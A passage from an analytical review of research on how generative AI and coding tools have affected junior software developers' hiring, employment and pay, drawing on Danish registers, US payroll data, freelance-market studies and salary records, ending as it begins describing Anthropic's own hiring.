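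Junior employment at these firms was steady before their first integrator advertisement, began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This timing supports the idea that AI was the cause, but it fits poorly with the explanation based on expectations. If firms had cut hiring in early 2023 in anticipation, those that first advertised in 2024 should have been losing juniors before the advertisement appeared. The eight-quarter figure rests on the few firms that had advertised by early 2023, because the data end two years later.

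### Denmark's surveys and registers

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers about AI in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 people to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, through the digital mailbox every Dane has for official letters. About 25,000 replied each time. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024. This is a big advantage over LinkedIn data, which depend on people keeping their profiles up to date and contain no actual wages.

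The surveys covered eleven occupations that chatbots could affect early: software developers, IT support specialists, accountants, customer support specialists, financial advisors, HR professionals, journalists, legal professionals, marketing professionals, office clerks and teachers. According to their staff, about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, and Humlum and Vestergaard treat these workplaces as the adopters.

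Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor had such encouragement, but the gap existed before ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, using a chatbot had not changed earnings or hours by more than 2% on average. The same was true for daily users and for those who reported saving more than an hour a day. Consistent with this, 97.7% of users reported no effect on their earnings.

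Danish software developers can negotiate their pay individually, so employers have more freedom to reward extra output from them than from teachers. Developers also reported some of the highest use and largest time savings, but there was no significant effect on their earnings. The estimates for single occupations are much less precise than the overall average, so a moderate raise or cut for developers could have gone undetected.

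The title of an earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), summed up these results. In the 2026 version, Humlum and Vestergaard also report that early-career employment had fallen in several of the Danish occupations, including software development, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI. But they found that the workplaces that encouraged AI were not responsible for the decline. The share of early-career workers there didn't change relative to other workplaces, and the data exclude an effect larger than a third of a percentage point.

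In Denmark, early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that AI adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of this fall, by multiplying the largest effect their data allow (0.33 points) by the share of workplaces that encouraged AI (43%). They call the possible contribution a small fraction, but it is nearly a quarter of the fall. The calculation also pools all eleven occupations, and any effect on junior developers could be larger than the average.

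Work did change in other ways. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. In workplaces that promoted AI, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks. Some developers, for instance, fed their coding assistant corrections and examples from their own projects. If employers use the time AI saves for other work, they have less reason to cut jobs.

### Why a fall in hiring can leave headcount flat

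Hosseini and Lichtinger's averages show how the same change can look large or small. The average adopter has 546 employees, about 226 of them juniors, and hires about 59 juniors a year. The table applies the study's estimates for hiring and departures to such a firm for one year, assuming it would otherwise have stayed the same size.

| Measure | Without the effect | With the effect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
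| Juniors hired in the year | 59 | 43 | −27% |
| Juniors at the end of the year | 226 | 214 | −5% |
| All employees at the end of the year | 546 | 534 | −2% |

Graduates looking for a first job face the 27% fall, but the firm's total employment falls by only 2%, which is within Chen and Stratton's limit of 2.9%. If the firm also increased its senior staff by 4%, its headcount wouldn't fall at all. The American résumé results are therefore compatible with the flat employment at Jellyfish's customers.

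This arithmetic can't explain the Danish result, because Humlum and Vestergaard looked at young workers separately. A 9% fall in the number of young workers would have lowered their share of employment by about 0.7 percentage points, roughly twice the largest effect consistent with the Danish data. Other differences between the studies must explain the result.

| | Chen and Stratton | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Humlum and Vestergaard |
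|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Customers of Jellyfish | US firms | Danish workplaces |
| Data end | March 2026 | March 2025 | December 2024 |
| Technology | Coding assistants and agents | Any generative AI | Chatbots |
| Sign of adoption | Use of a coding tool | An advertisement for an integrator | Encouragement to use chatbots |
| Who counts as junior | No separate group in the main employment estimates | The two lowest job grades | Early-career workers |

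The definition of adoption probably matters most. An employer can encourage people to use ChatGPT at almost no cost. Hiring someone to build AI into the firm's work is a much bigger commitment, and a firm that does so may already have particular jobs in mind to automate. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements show who uses such tools. That doubt is reasonable for everyday use, but the advertisements may be a better guide to which firms plan to automate work. However, Danish workplaces that encouraged use, offered training and had their own chatbot didn't cut early-career jobs either.

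Workers at firms counted as non-adopters may also use AI, in which case the difference between the two groups understates its effect. Even at Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one for work. In earlier work with Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from a firm's first business license for Copilot or Cursor, which would miss an engineer who had been using a personal account for months.

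Employers' expectations about AI could also hide an effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as one possible reason for Denmark's fall in early-career jobs. If employers froze hiring whether or not they had adopted chatbots, comparing adopters with non-adopters would not reveal the effect. Labor law is a less likely explanation for the difference between Denmark and the US, because hiring and firing cost little in both countries.

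The Danish and American résumé data both end before agents had spread widely. Chen and Stratton's data continue for another year, but their main employment estimates aren't specific to juniors. So none of the three studies shows how agents have affected junior developers' jobs.

Two years is also too short to tell whether firms have cut junior hiring permanently. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a temporary freeze could happen. In its model, companies have a fixed number of tasks and a limited supply of experienced staff. Suppose ten seniors complete six tasks each and twenty juniors complete two each, for a total of 100. AI then makes everyone 50% more productive. The seniors can now do 90 tasks, and three or four juniors can do the rest. Junior jobs fall by more than 80%, even though AI helped both groups equally.

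But seniors leave, and a company that has trained few juniors eventually runs short of replacements and starts hiring juniors again. If each year 20% of seniors leave and 10% of juniors stay and qualify to replace them, the company needs two juniors for every senior in the long run, however much AI raises productivity. If AI instead mainly helps juniors learn, and twice as many qualify each year, the company needs only one junior per senior, which is a permanent reduction.

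## Young workers in US payroll records

Comparisons of firms are limited because it is hard to tell which firms really use AI, and because most of the evidence on juniors ends before coding agents spread. Payroll records show how many people of each age work in each occupation, so researchers can check whether young people's employment has weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI, whichever firm employs them. Since August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues have done this with American data in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, and the latest version runs to June 2026. They call their results "early, descriptive indicators" and don't claim to have measured what AI caused, because exposed occupations differ from others in many ways.

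### The ADP records

ADP is the largest payroll company in the United States and processes pay for firms with over 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the firms that have records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gives them 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. A second, smaller sample goes back to January 2018 and covers the period before the pandemic. About 30% of workers have no recorded job title, so the researchers use the same person's title from another month where possible.

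The sample overrepresents large firms, manufacturing and wholesale trade. It excludes any firm that opened or closed during the period, so a graduate who joined a startup founded in 2024 doesn't appear. Employment at the firms in the sample grew 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice as fast as in the whole country.

The most exposed fifth of occupations includes software developers, accountants, receptionists and customer service representatives. The next fifth includes lawyers, graphic designers and financial analysts. Plumbers, cleaners and construction laborers are in the least exposed fifth.

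### How a fall of 11% becomes a gap of 19%

From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 until June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose about 10% in the other three. Suppose each group started with 1,000 young workers. The less exposed group now has 1,100 and the more exposed group has 890. To keep pace, the more exposed group would also have needed 1,100, so it is 210 short, or 19%:

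0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81.

Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. If hospitals had hired more young nursing assistants for unrelated reasons, the gap would have widened even if nothing had changed for young developers. The 11% figure therefore better indicates how many exposed jobs young people have lost, while the 19% figure measures how far those jobs have fallen behind the less exposed ones.

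The more exposed occupations had about 57% of this age group's jobs in 2022, so their decline took about six percentage points off young people's total employment. Growth in other occupations offset most of that loss, leaving the total 1.9% lower. Employment grew in every older age group, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4% across all ages. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) list the lack of widespread job losses first in their summary of findings.

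The headline figure has risen with each version of the paper, from 13% in August 2025 to 16% that November and 19% in August 2026, but part of the rise comes from a change in method. The first two figures compared occupations within the same firm, which removed the effect of anything that hit the whole firm equally. The latest figure is a simple ratio. By that measure, the gap was already 15% in the data to July 2025, so it has widened by four points rather than six.

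The within-firm estimates have weakened. In the latest data, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which includes software developers, fell about 7% relative to the least exposed fifth at the same firm. In the second most exposed fifth, it fell about 11%. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues select firms by the stricter rules of August 2025, the estimate for the most exposed fifth is less than half what it was then and is no longer statistically significant. They attribute the change to better matching of job titles with exposure scores and to filling in missing titles. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up.

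### Software developers by age

The best-known result is that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak by July 2025. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the same decline by September 2025, while employment of older developers continued to grow.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the results monthly on its *Canaries dashboard*. The October 21, 2026 update describes large declines in employment for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for everyone older. Press reports on the dashboard, which launched with data through April 2026, put the youngest group's decline since November 2022 at more than 20% and the growth among developers aged 41 to 49 also at more than 20%.

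A collapse in demand for software does not easily explain the losses among young developers, given the growth among older ones. But age is an imperfect measure of experience. A 35-year-old former teacher in a first programming job counts as mid-career, and a 25-year-old who left college early may already work at mid-level.

### The ages closest to mid-level

A graduate who starts work at 22 has three to seven years' experience between 25 and 29, so the 26–30 group is the closest to mid-level. The table covers all occupations, not just software. It shows how employment in the most exposed fifth changed relative to the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

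| Age | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| 26–30 | −4.8 (3.3) | −7.4 (2.8) |
| 31–34 | −1.4 (3.0) | −3.0 (2.8) |
| 35–40 | +0.1 (3.1) | −3.2 (2.6) |
| 41–49 | +3.1 (3.2) | +1.7 (2.4) |

For ages 26 to 30, the decline is less than half as large as for the youngest workers and is statistically significant only in the sample that starts in 2021. For ages 31 to 34, the estimates are close to zero. Mid-level workers in exposed jobs have therefore seen little decline so far, though the dashboard describes modest declines among developers just above 25.

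Some of the fall among 26- to 30-year-olds may be due to the earlier shortage of juniors, as that smaller group has aged. People aged 26 to 30 in June 2026 were between 22 and 27 when ChatGPT came out. If firms hired fewer graduates in 2023, they have fewer 26-year-olds now, even if their demand for mid-level staff hasn't changed. The gap could keep moving up the age groups for years.

### Fewer hires, mostly where AI automates tasks

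Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at all ages. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in less exposed ones, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised them. The employment gap comes from hiring, as in the studies of Copilot buyers and of firms that advertised for AI integrators. However, the researchers cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

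The decline also depends on how people use AI. The researchers used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate AI use that automates work from use that helps people do it, and controlled for total use. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 10% for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation score. The drop was about 4% for ages 26 to 30 and smaller for older workers. Use that helps people do their work had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, and employment of workers aged 41 to 49 rose slightly in occupations where such use was common.

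Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence of how AI might be causing the gap. An interest-rate rise or a weak graduate market wouldn't obviously hit the young hardest in jobs where people hand whole tasks to a chatbot. But the index's definition of automation is debatable for programming. A user who pastes in a Python script, asks Claude to fix an error and returns with the next error counts as automating the task, though many programmers would call that getting help.

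The researchers also tested the idea that AI replaces codified knowledge. They had a language model score 7,514 job titles for how much each relied on codified and tacit knowledge. Employment grew more slowly for the youngest workers in jobs that relied heavily on codified knowledge, and faster for older workers in jobs that relied on tacit knowledge. The result for the youngest workers is no longer significant after controlling for how many workers in an occupation have degrees. The instructions to the model listed programming as an example of codified knowledge, so the scores aren't independent evidence that programming is codified knowledge.

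### Interest rates and a slow job market

The researchers tested three alternative explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. The next table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25, in the same units as before.

| What the comparison allows for | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
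| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and firms that stop expanding need fewer beginners. To test whether this explained the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used other economists' estimates of how employment in each occupation responds to rates. Jobs exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates on average, because the most sensitive jobs include construction work. Allowing for this sensitivity barely changed the gap, which also kept widening after rates peaked.

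The test is limited because its estimates of sensitivity to interest rates come from before 2020, mostly reflect industries that make goods, and don't separate young workers from old. Software startups funded by investors may respond to rates in ways these estimates don't capture.

Timing gives the explanation some support. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that the decline within firms became statistically significant only in 2024. They concluded that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall, and gave young software developers as an example of a group affected by several causes. A later start is also more plausible if AI contributed to the decline, since few employers could have replaced a junior developer with the ChatGPT of early 2023.

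Even without AI, a general shortage of openings could also hurt young people in exposed jobs. Fortune (2026) mentions a June 2026 analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that points to a broader decline in job openings. This is a problem for the comparison because workers enter the 22–25 age group in different ways. A stock clerk hired at 19 enters it on turning 22, but a software developer usually enters it by getting a job after college. When all firms hire less, the number of young developers therefore falls faster than the number of young stock clerks.

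Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people in more and less exposed occupations start work at more similar ages. That suggests the general slowdown isn't the whole explanation, but the slowdown could still account for some of the fall among developers.

### The pandemic boom and earlier trends

During the 2020 lockdowns, people who worked at computers kept their jobs while restaurants and hotels closed. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, peaked in mid-2020 and then declined. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that AI exposure hadn't meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before language models, even during the pandemic. In the 2026 version,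 they dropped that claim and treated the earlier trends as a reason for caution. They also cited research that found exposed jobs deteriorating before ChatGPT.

They reply that the boom had already reversed by November 2022, when the relative position of exposed jobs was back at about its 2018–2019 level. It has since dropped about 17 points further. A return to normal should have stopped at the earlier level, but this decline continued for more than three years.

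This works better for exposed occupations in general than for software, where the hiring boom came later. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025), software was the only field it examined where vacancies more than doubled in 2022. Raymond and Dillon's companies were also still hiring heavily at the start of that year. Developers hired during the boom would still have been on the payroll in November 2022, so developer employment was probably above normal when the comparison starts. CIO Dive reported in late 2025 that Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, partly blamed the weak technology job market on overstaffing after the pandemic.

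Brynjolfsson and colleagues also removed all computer occupations from the data, and the gap hardly changed (19.0 points instead of 19.3). Removing technology firms reduced it to 16.6 points. This shows that young people have lost ground in exposed jobs outside technology, where there was no comparable boom. The boom may still have caused the losses within technology. Over-hiring could explain most of the losses among young developers even if AI caused those among young customer service staff.

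The geographic pattern is ambiguous in the same way. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell about 21% in the West but only 7% in the South. It also fell most, by about 19%, in the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of their workforce. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but states with many technology companies probably also had more over-hiring to correct.

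### The tax on software development

Until 2022, American companies could deduct the full cost of developing software from their income in the year they spent the money. A provision of the 2017 tax law then made them spread the deduction over five years for work done in the US. A company that spent its entire $1 million in revenue on developers' salaries made no profit, but it could deduct only a tenth of the salaries in the first year. It therefore owed tax on $900,000, which at the 21% corporate rate is $189,000. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025.

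The timing of the tax change fits the fall in hiring, and such a tax bill could easily stop a small company from taking on another developer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue in a footnote that the change can't explain the gap, which persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. As with over-hiring, their argument doesn't show how much the tax change hurt developers.

The ages of the developers affected are better evidence, because the rule applied equally to senior and junior developers' salaries, yet employment of older developers grew. The tax change could still have hurt juniors most if companies responded by freezing hiring. In that case, junior employment should have begun to recover after the reversal, but more than a year later the dashboard still showed a large fall. The tax change probably worsened an already bad market but was not the main reason juniors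 did so much worse than seniors.

### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler offer a rival explanation, that remote work has discouraged employers from hiring beginners. Its effect is hard to separate from that of AI because the two affect many of the same jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that accounting for remote work reduced the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Young people also lost ground in AI-exposed jobs usually done in person, such as bank teller and receptionist. The team then replicated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, measuring the junior share of new hires. When they considered AI exposure and remote work together, only AI exposure predicted a fall in that share. Lambert and Schindler had found the reverse in data from online profiles.

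Nobody has explained the disagreement. The payroll study defines juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler use a seniority grade based on the job, and the two samples contain different firms. The result in jobs that can't be done from home is a good reason to doubt that remote work explains the whole pattern, but it reveals little about developers, because few of them have such jobs.

### Education

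Education is the most serious challenge to the headline estimate. Controlling for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation roughly halves the estimated fall, from 17.9 to 9.1 percentage points. With all three controls, the estimated fall is 8.0 points and is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3).

If something other than AI has hurt young graduates, the smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect. For example, students who spent much of 2020 and 2021 in online classes may have learned less, and employers may have noticed. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people acquire at college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure, and the larger estimate is better.

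The data can't easily separate the effects of AI exposure and education because exposed jobs and graduate jobs overlap. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. The best evidence that education isn't the whole explanation comes from occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. Among young workers in this group, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, and a similar split appears up to age 30, which disrupted college courses can't explain.

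In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, however, young people's employment fell overall, and AI exposure made much less difference. Most software developers have degrees, so this comparison is more relevant to junior developers. It suggests that young graduates in jobs less exposed to AI share some of their trouble.

### The gap in national surveys

The American Community Survey, a large yearly government survey, shows a much smaller gap than the ADP data. From 2022 to 2024, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell 2.2 points relative to the least exposed, and the confidence interval includes zero. The ADP data show a relative fall of 13.2 points over the same period. Restricting the survey to full-time employees like those in the ADP sample makes almost no difference.

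In professional, information and financial services, the sector that includes software companies, the gap is similar in the two sources, at 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the ADP payroll data. The sources differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers gained ground in the survey and lost some in the ADP data. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the 2024 responses. Using unweighted counts roughly doubles the survey's overall gap to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's.

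The 19% figure therefore isn't a reliable estimate for the whole economy. For software, the two sources agree, which confirms that the gap exists but not that AI caused it. The Current Population Survey, the usual source for US unemployment figures, is little help because it reaches only 23 to 48 developers aged 22 to 25 each month.

### Software job postings in late 2026

Demand for developers has begun to recover. Indeed's index of software job postings, set to 100 in February 2020, was around 65 in early 2025, after the 2022 boom collapsed. It rose 7% in five months, from 67.4 on December 5, 2025, to 72.1 on May 1, 2026, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*. In June it was still 27.5% below its pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs had returned to about their earlier level, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm.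 Software's share of postings was also growing in most of the other large, rich economies Hiring Lab examined, but not in Germany or France.

By October, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported a 15% rise in US software listings, led by senior and AI-related roles. The Indeed index combines postings at all levels, so it doesn't show how many are open to beginners. But if senior roles are leading the recovery while employment of the youngest developers remains far below its 2022 level, people looking for a first job are probably getting few of the new openings.

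Job postings are also a less reliable sign of hiring than they used to be. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs while being less intent on filling them. Some of the rise in postings since 2025 may therefore reflect ads being easier to produce, and the number of developers firms hire could be growing more slowly than postings.

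## Freelance rates and salaries

US payroll records show that fewer young developers have jobs, but the value of their work also depends on what employers pay the ones they hire. Any fall in pay should appear first among freelancers, because clients set a new price for each job and can pay less without upsetting existing staff.

### Freelance jobs after ChatGPT

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) studied about 1.2 million fixed-price job posts on a large freelancing site from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared three kinds of work that ChatGPT could partly do (writing, engineering, and software, app and web development) with data entry, video and audio jobs, which they considered mostly manual. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for those three kinds of work fell 21% relative to the manual jobs. The fall was 30% for writing, 21% for software and 10%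 for engineering.

The site's overall totals point to a smaller fall for software. Software's share of posts fell from 35.3% to 33.7% while the manual jobs' share rose from 12.4% to 13.6%, a fall of about 13% relative to the manual jobs. The main estimate is probably larger because it gives small countries as much weight as large ones. But ChatGPT can also help with data entry, so the comparison with manual jobs may understate the effect.

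In the published version of the study, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) add that the remaining jobs were more complex and better paid. According to The Decoder, applications per post rose by 8.6%, the number of skills clients asked for by 2.2% and clients' budgets by 5.7%. Average budgets can rise without clients paying more for the same work, for example if $50 bug fixes disappear and $2,000 websites remain.

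*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork until April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than freelancers in less affected occupations. The release of AI image generators had almost the same effect on designers and artists. Neither affected group includes programmers.

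The most successful freelancers were no safer than the rest and may have lost more work. They charged more per job than others and did not significantly lower their prices. Among writers who found any work in a given month, the number of jobs fell by 4.7% and earnings by 5.1%, so pay per job hardly changed, although the earnings figure is imprecise. Freelancers mostly lost work rather than accepting lower prices, even in a market without fixed salaries.

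### Freelance programmers

Studies that look at programmers separately have conflicting results. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research by Qiao and colleagues in which web developers completed more tasks and earned more on average after ChatGPT's release. This is hard to reconcile with a 21% fall in software posts, unless the remaining work went to fewer people or the freelancing sites differed.

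Demand also changed unevenly within programming. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025) reports that demand for machine-learning programming grew by 24% and demand for building AI chatbots nearly tripled. But demand for novices generally declined, even in these fields, where ChatGPT complements people's skills.

More competition can lower prices even when demand doesn't fall. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes a study by Manav Raj, Shun Yiu and Robert Seamans of 312,143 freelancers. Demand for software development was less affected than demand for writing or translation, but many more people began to bid for software work, particularly from abroad. Some may have used AI to overcome a language barrier or a lack of formal training. Established freelancers in such fields then bid for fewer jobs worth over $1,000 and more lower-priced ones. A skilled developer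 who does this may earn less even at the same hourly rate.

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) has the longest series, with Upwork data through March 2026. In the last year of the data, clients in the job categories most exposed to AI had moved toward cheaper freelancers. The gap in demand between the more expensive half of freelancers and the cheaper half had narrowed about 8% more in those categories than in unexposed ones. But chance could explain the result, because about 12% of random shuffles of the exposure scores among categories produced a shift at least as large.

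The result also mainly concerns writers and translators. The exposure score is the share of tasks that a language model alone could speed up by at least half. Translators score 0.80 and front-end web developers 0.31, but back-end and full-stack developers score only 0.05, about the same as illustrators. Because the study treats many programmers as almost unexposed, it is weak evidence that their credentials have lost value.

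### Paying for hours and paying for results

*The Invisible Hand* (2025) reports that the median minimum budget for freelance jobs involving generative AI was 1.42 times that for other jobs. Much of this difference may reflect bigger jobs rather than higher pay for AI skills. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), which separates rates from hours on Upwork, reports that the hourly rates clients posted for AI-related and other work differed by about 9%, and by only 1.5% after adjustment, but that AI-related contracts involved substantially more hours.

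A freelancer's hourly rate can stay the same while the price of routine work falls. Suppose a client wants a script that imports a supplier's price list, and a freelancer quotes $400 for ten hours at $40 an hour. With AI, the job takes four hours. At first the freelancer can still charge $400 and earn $100 an hour. But the client can try the tool and see how quickly it works, and other bidders can use it too. The price then drops toward $160, which is still $40 an hour but 60% less than the original quote.

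*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most of them used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market. Their accounts suggest that clients who have the same tools are starting to base prices on the faster working time. Thirty interviews are too few to show how common this kind of pricing is, but data on hourly rates would miss it.

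### Base salaries in payroll records

Generative AI has barely affected employees' pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that inflation-adjusted annual base pay in the ADP payroll records followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations and across age groups, even as young people's employment diverged by about 20 percentage points. In Denmark, too, using a chatbot had no detectable effect on earnings.

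Average pay can mislead when the mix of workers changes, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in AI-exposed jobs, for older workers as well as young ones. Starting pay for young hires had no obvious relationship with AI exposure, while starting pay for older hires rose slightly faster in exposed jobs.

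Young software developers were something of an exception. After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the difference later shrank. Employers were also employing fewer young developers, so the faster growth probably doesn't mean that they valued them more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut hiring mainly among lower-paid young developers, or that fewer young people were available for these jobs.

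Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions and company shares, and shares can be a large part of a developer's pay. If a company halves the share grants of a developer who earns a $130,000 salary and $50,000 a year in shares, total pay falls by 14% but base pay doesn't change. The payroll data therefore can't rule out a substantial pay cut at technology companies, where an employer can offer new recruits fewer shares without changing the advertised salary.

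### Starting pay by seniority

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025) reach a different conclusion in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*. They used Revelio Labs' records on 138 million American workers and scored each firm's exposure to AI from the occupations of its staff in October 2022. They compared starting pay at the least exposed fifth of firms with starting pay at the rest, weighting firms so that the two groups had a similar mix of sizes and industries.

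After ChatGPT's release, starting pay at the more exposed firms fell by 6.3% for juniors and 5.9% for mid-level workers relative to the least exposed firms. Senior pay didn't change significantly. In the information sector, which includes software and media companies, starting pay for all levels combined fell by about 13%.

The mid-level result is especially useful because most studies of firms combine mid-level and senior staff. Mid-level jobs made up a growing share of new positions at exposed firms, while the junior share shrank. Azar and colleagues think quicker promotions and displaced juniors increased the supply of mid-level workers faster than demand grew, which pushed mid-level pay down.

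These figures call for caution because they cover all occupations and because a firm can be exposed to AI without using it. The fall also began almost immediately, when few employers could have made much use of ChatGPT, so the end of the hiring boom may have contributed.

The pay data are a bigger problem. Revelio Labs has actual salaries for some jobs, from visa applications, job advertisements and workers' own reports. It predicts the rest from details such as job title, seniority, employer and location. If a company starts hiring for titles that usually pay less, its predicted pay falls even if it hasn't cut any salary. Azar and colleagues found that their series closely tracked official wage data between 2014 and 2024, but they compared average pay for all staff, which can't confirm a fall specific to juniors.

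The share of junior and mid-level recruits with degrees also fell at exposed firms. By contrast, newly hired experienced engineers at companies that bought Copilot had more education than before. Azar and colleagues suggest that exposed firms now give mid-level titles to people who would previously have been juniors. If so, part of the fall in mid-level pay comes from this change in titles, and established mid-level developers may not have lost any pay.

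The payroll records are better evidence about base pay because they show what employers paid. But they mostly cover large firms that stayed in business for the whole period, so starting pay could have fallen at other firms.

### Why salaries move less than hiring

Employers are reluctant to cut either existing staff's pay or the salaries they advertise. Many use a pay scale that covers several teams, and a company that lowers it for new developers may have to explain why colleagues in the same job earn more. Hiring fewer people avoids that problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this reluctance to change wages as one possible reason pay stayed flat in their data.

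A company can also get more for the same money by raising its hiring standards, as companies that bought Copilot seem to have done for experienced engineers. If an $85,000 salary used to attract an average graduate and now attracts an excellent one, the price of programming skill has fallen at an unchanged salary.

Average salaries also leave out people who don't get hired. In this invented example, ten graduates look for programming jobs in each of two years. In the second year, every employer pays 5% less and most of the weaker candidates find no work.

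| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Strong candidates hired | 4 at $110,000 | 4 at $104,500 |
| Other candidates hired | 6 at $70,000 | 1 at $66,500 |
| Average salary of those hired | $86,000 | $96,900 |
| Total pay of all ten graduates | $860,000 | $484,500 |

A survey would show average starting salaries rising by 13%, even though every salary fell and half of the graduates had no programming job. Employers' total spending on the group fell by 44%. Starting salaries for computing graduates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many graduates found programming jobs.

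AI may also raise some programmers' pay while lowering others'. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Autor and Thompson on what happens when technology takes over part of a job. If it takes the easy tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their pay may rise while employment falls. If it takes the expert tasks, more people can do the job and pay may fall. Agents that can write a working payment system may therefore put more downward pressure on mid-level pay than tools that only finished a line of code.

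### The price of code and the price of a programmer

Routine code has almost certainly become cheaper, since coding assistants can now produce much of it in a fraction of the time. None of these studies tracks the price of an identical job over several years, so the size of the drop is unknown. Programmers' rates and salaries are easier to observe, and they have changed little.

A freelancer can sell a single script, but an employee's salary pays for a mixture of routine coding and other work. Suppose a graduate's work is worth $100,000 a year to an employer: $60,000 for routine coding and $40,000 for the rest, such as finding out what users need. The salary is $85,000. If AI halves the value of the routine coding, the graduate's work is worth $70,000. The employer could offer $65,000, but if it sticks to its pay scale, it won't hire this person. It will still hire a stronger graduate at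 the same $85,000 salary if that person's other work is worth $60,000, because their total is $90,000.

Flat salaries are poor evidence that junior developers' work has kept its value, and they may even be part of the reason hiring has fallen. If starting salaries come down, employers might hire some of the graduates they now reject.

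## Hiring at Anthropic and at employers that still recruit juniors

Data on thousands of firms can show that junior hiring fell, but not why managers stopped looking for juniors. Anthropic, which makes Claude and relies heavily on its own coding agents, has published an unusually detailed account of its hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes the company as a possible leading indicator for the rest of the economy. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), the researchers used employment records, AI usage logs, calendars, internal messages, staff surveys, interviewers' scorecards and long interviews with 17 employees.

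### A smaller share of a much larger staff

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the share of juniors fell from 27% to 9% among Anthropic's technical hires and from 21% to 14% among its technical staff. "Junior" seems to mean a low job grade here, since the report refers to "lower band" positions. Technical staff include researchers as well as software engineers.

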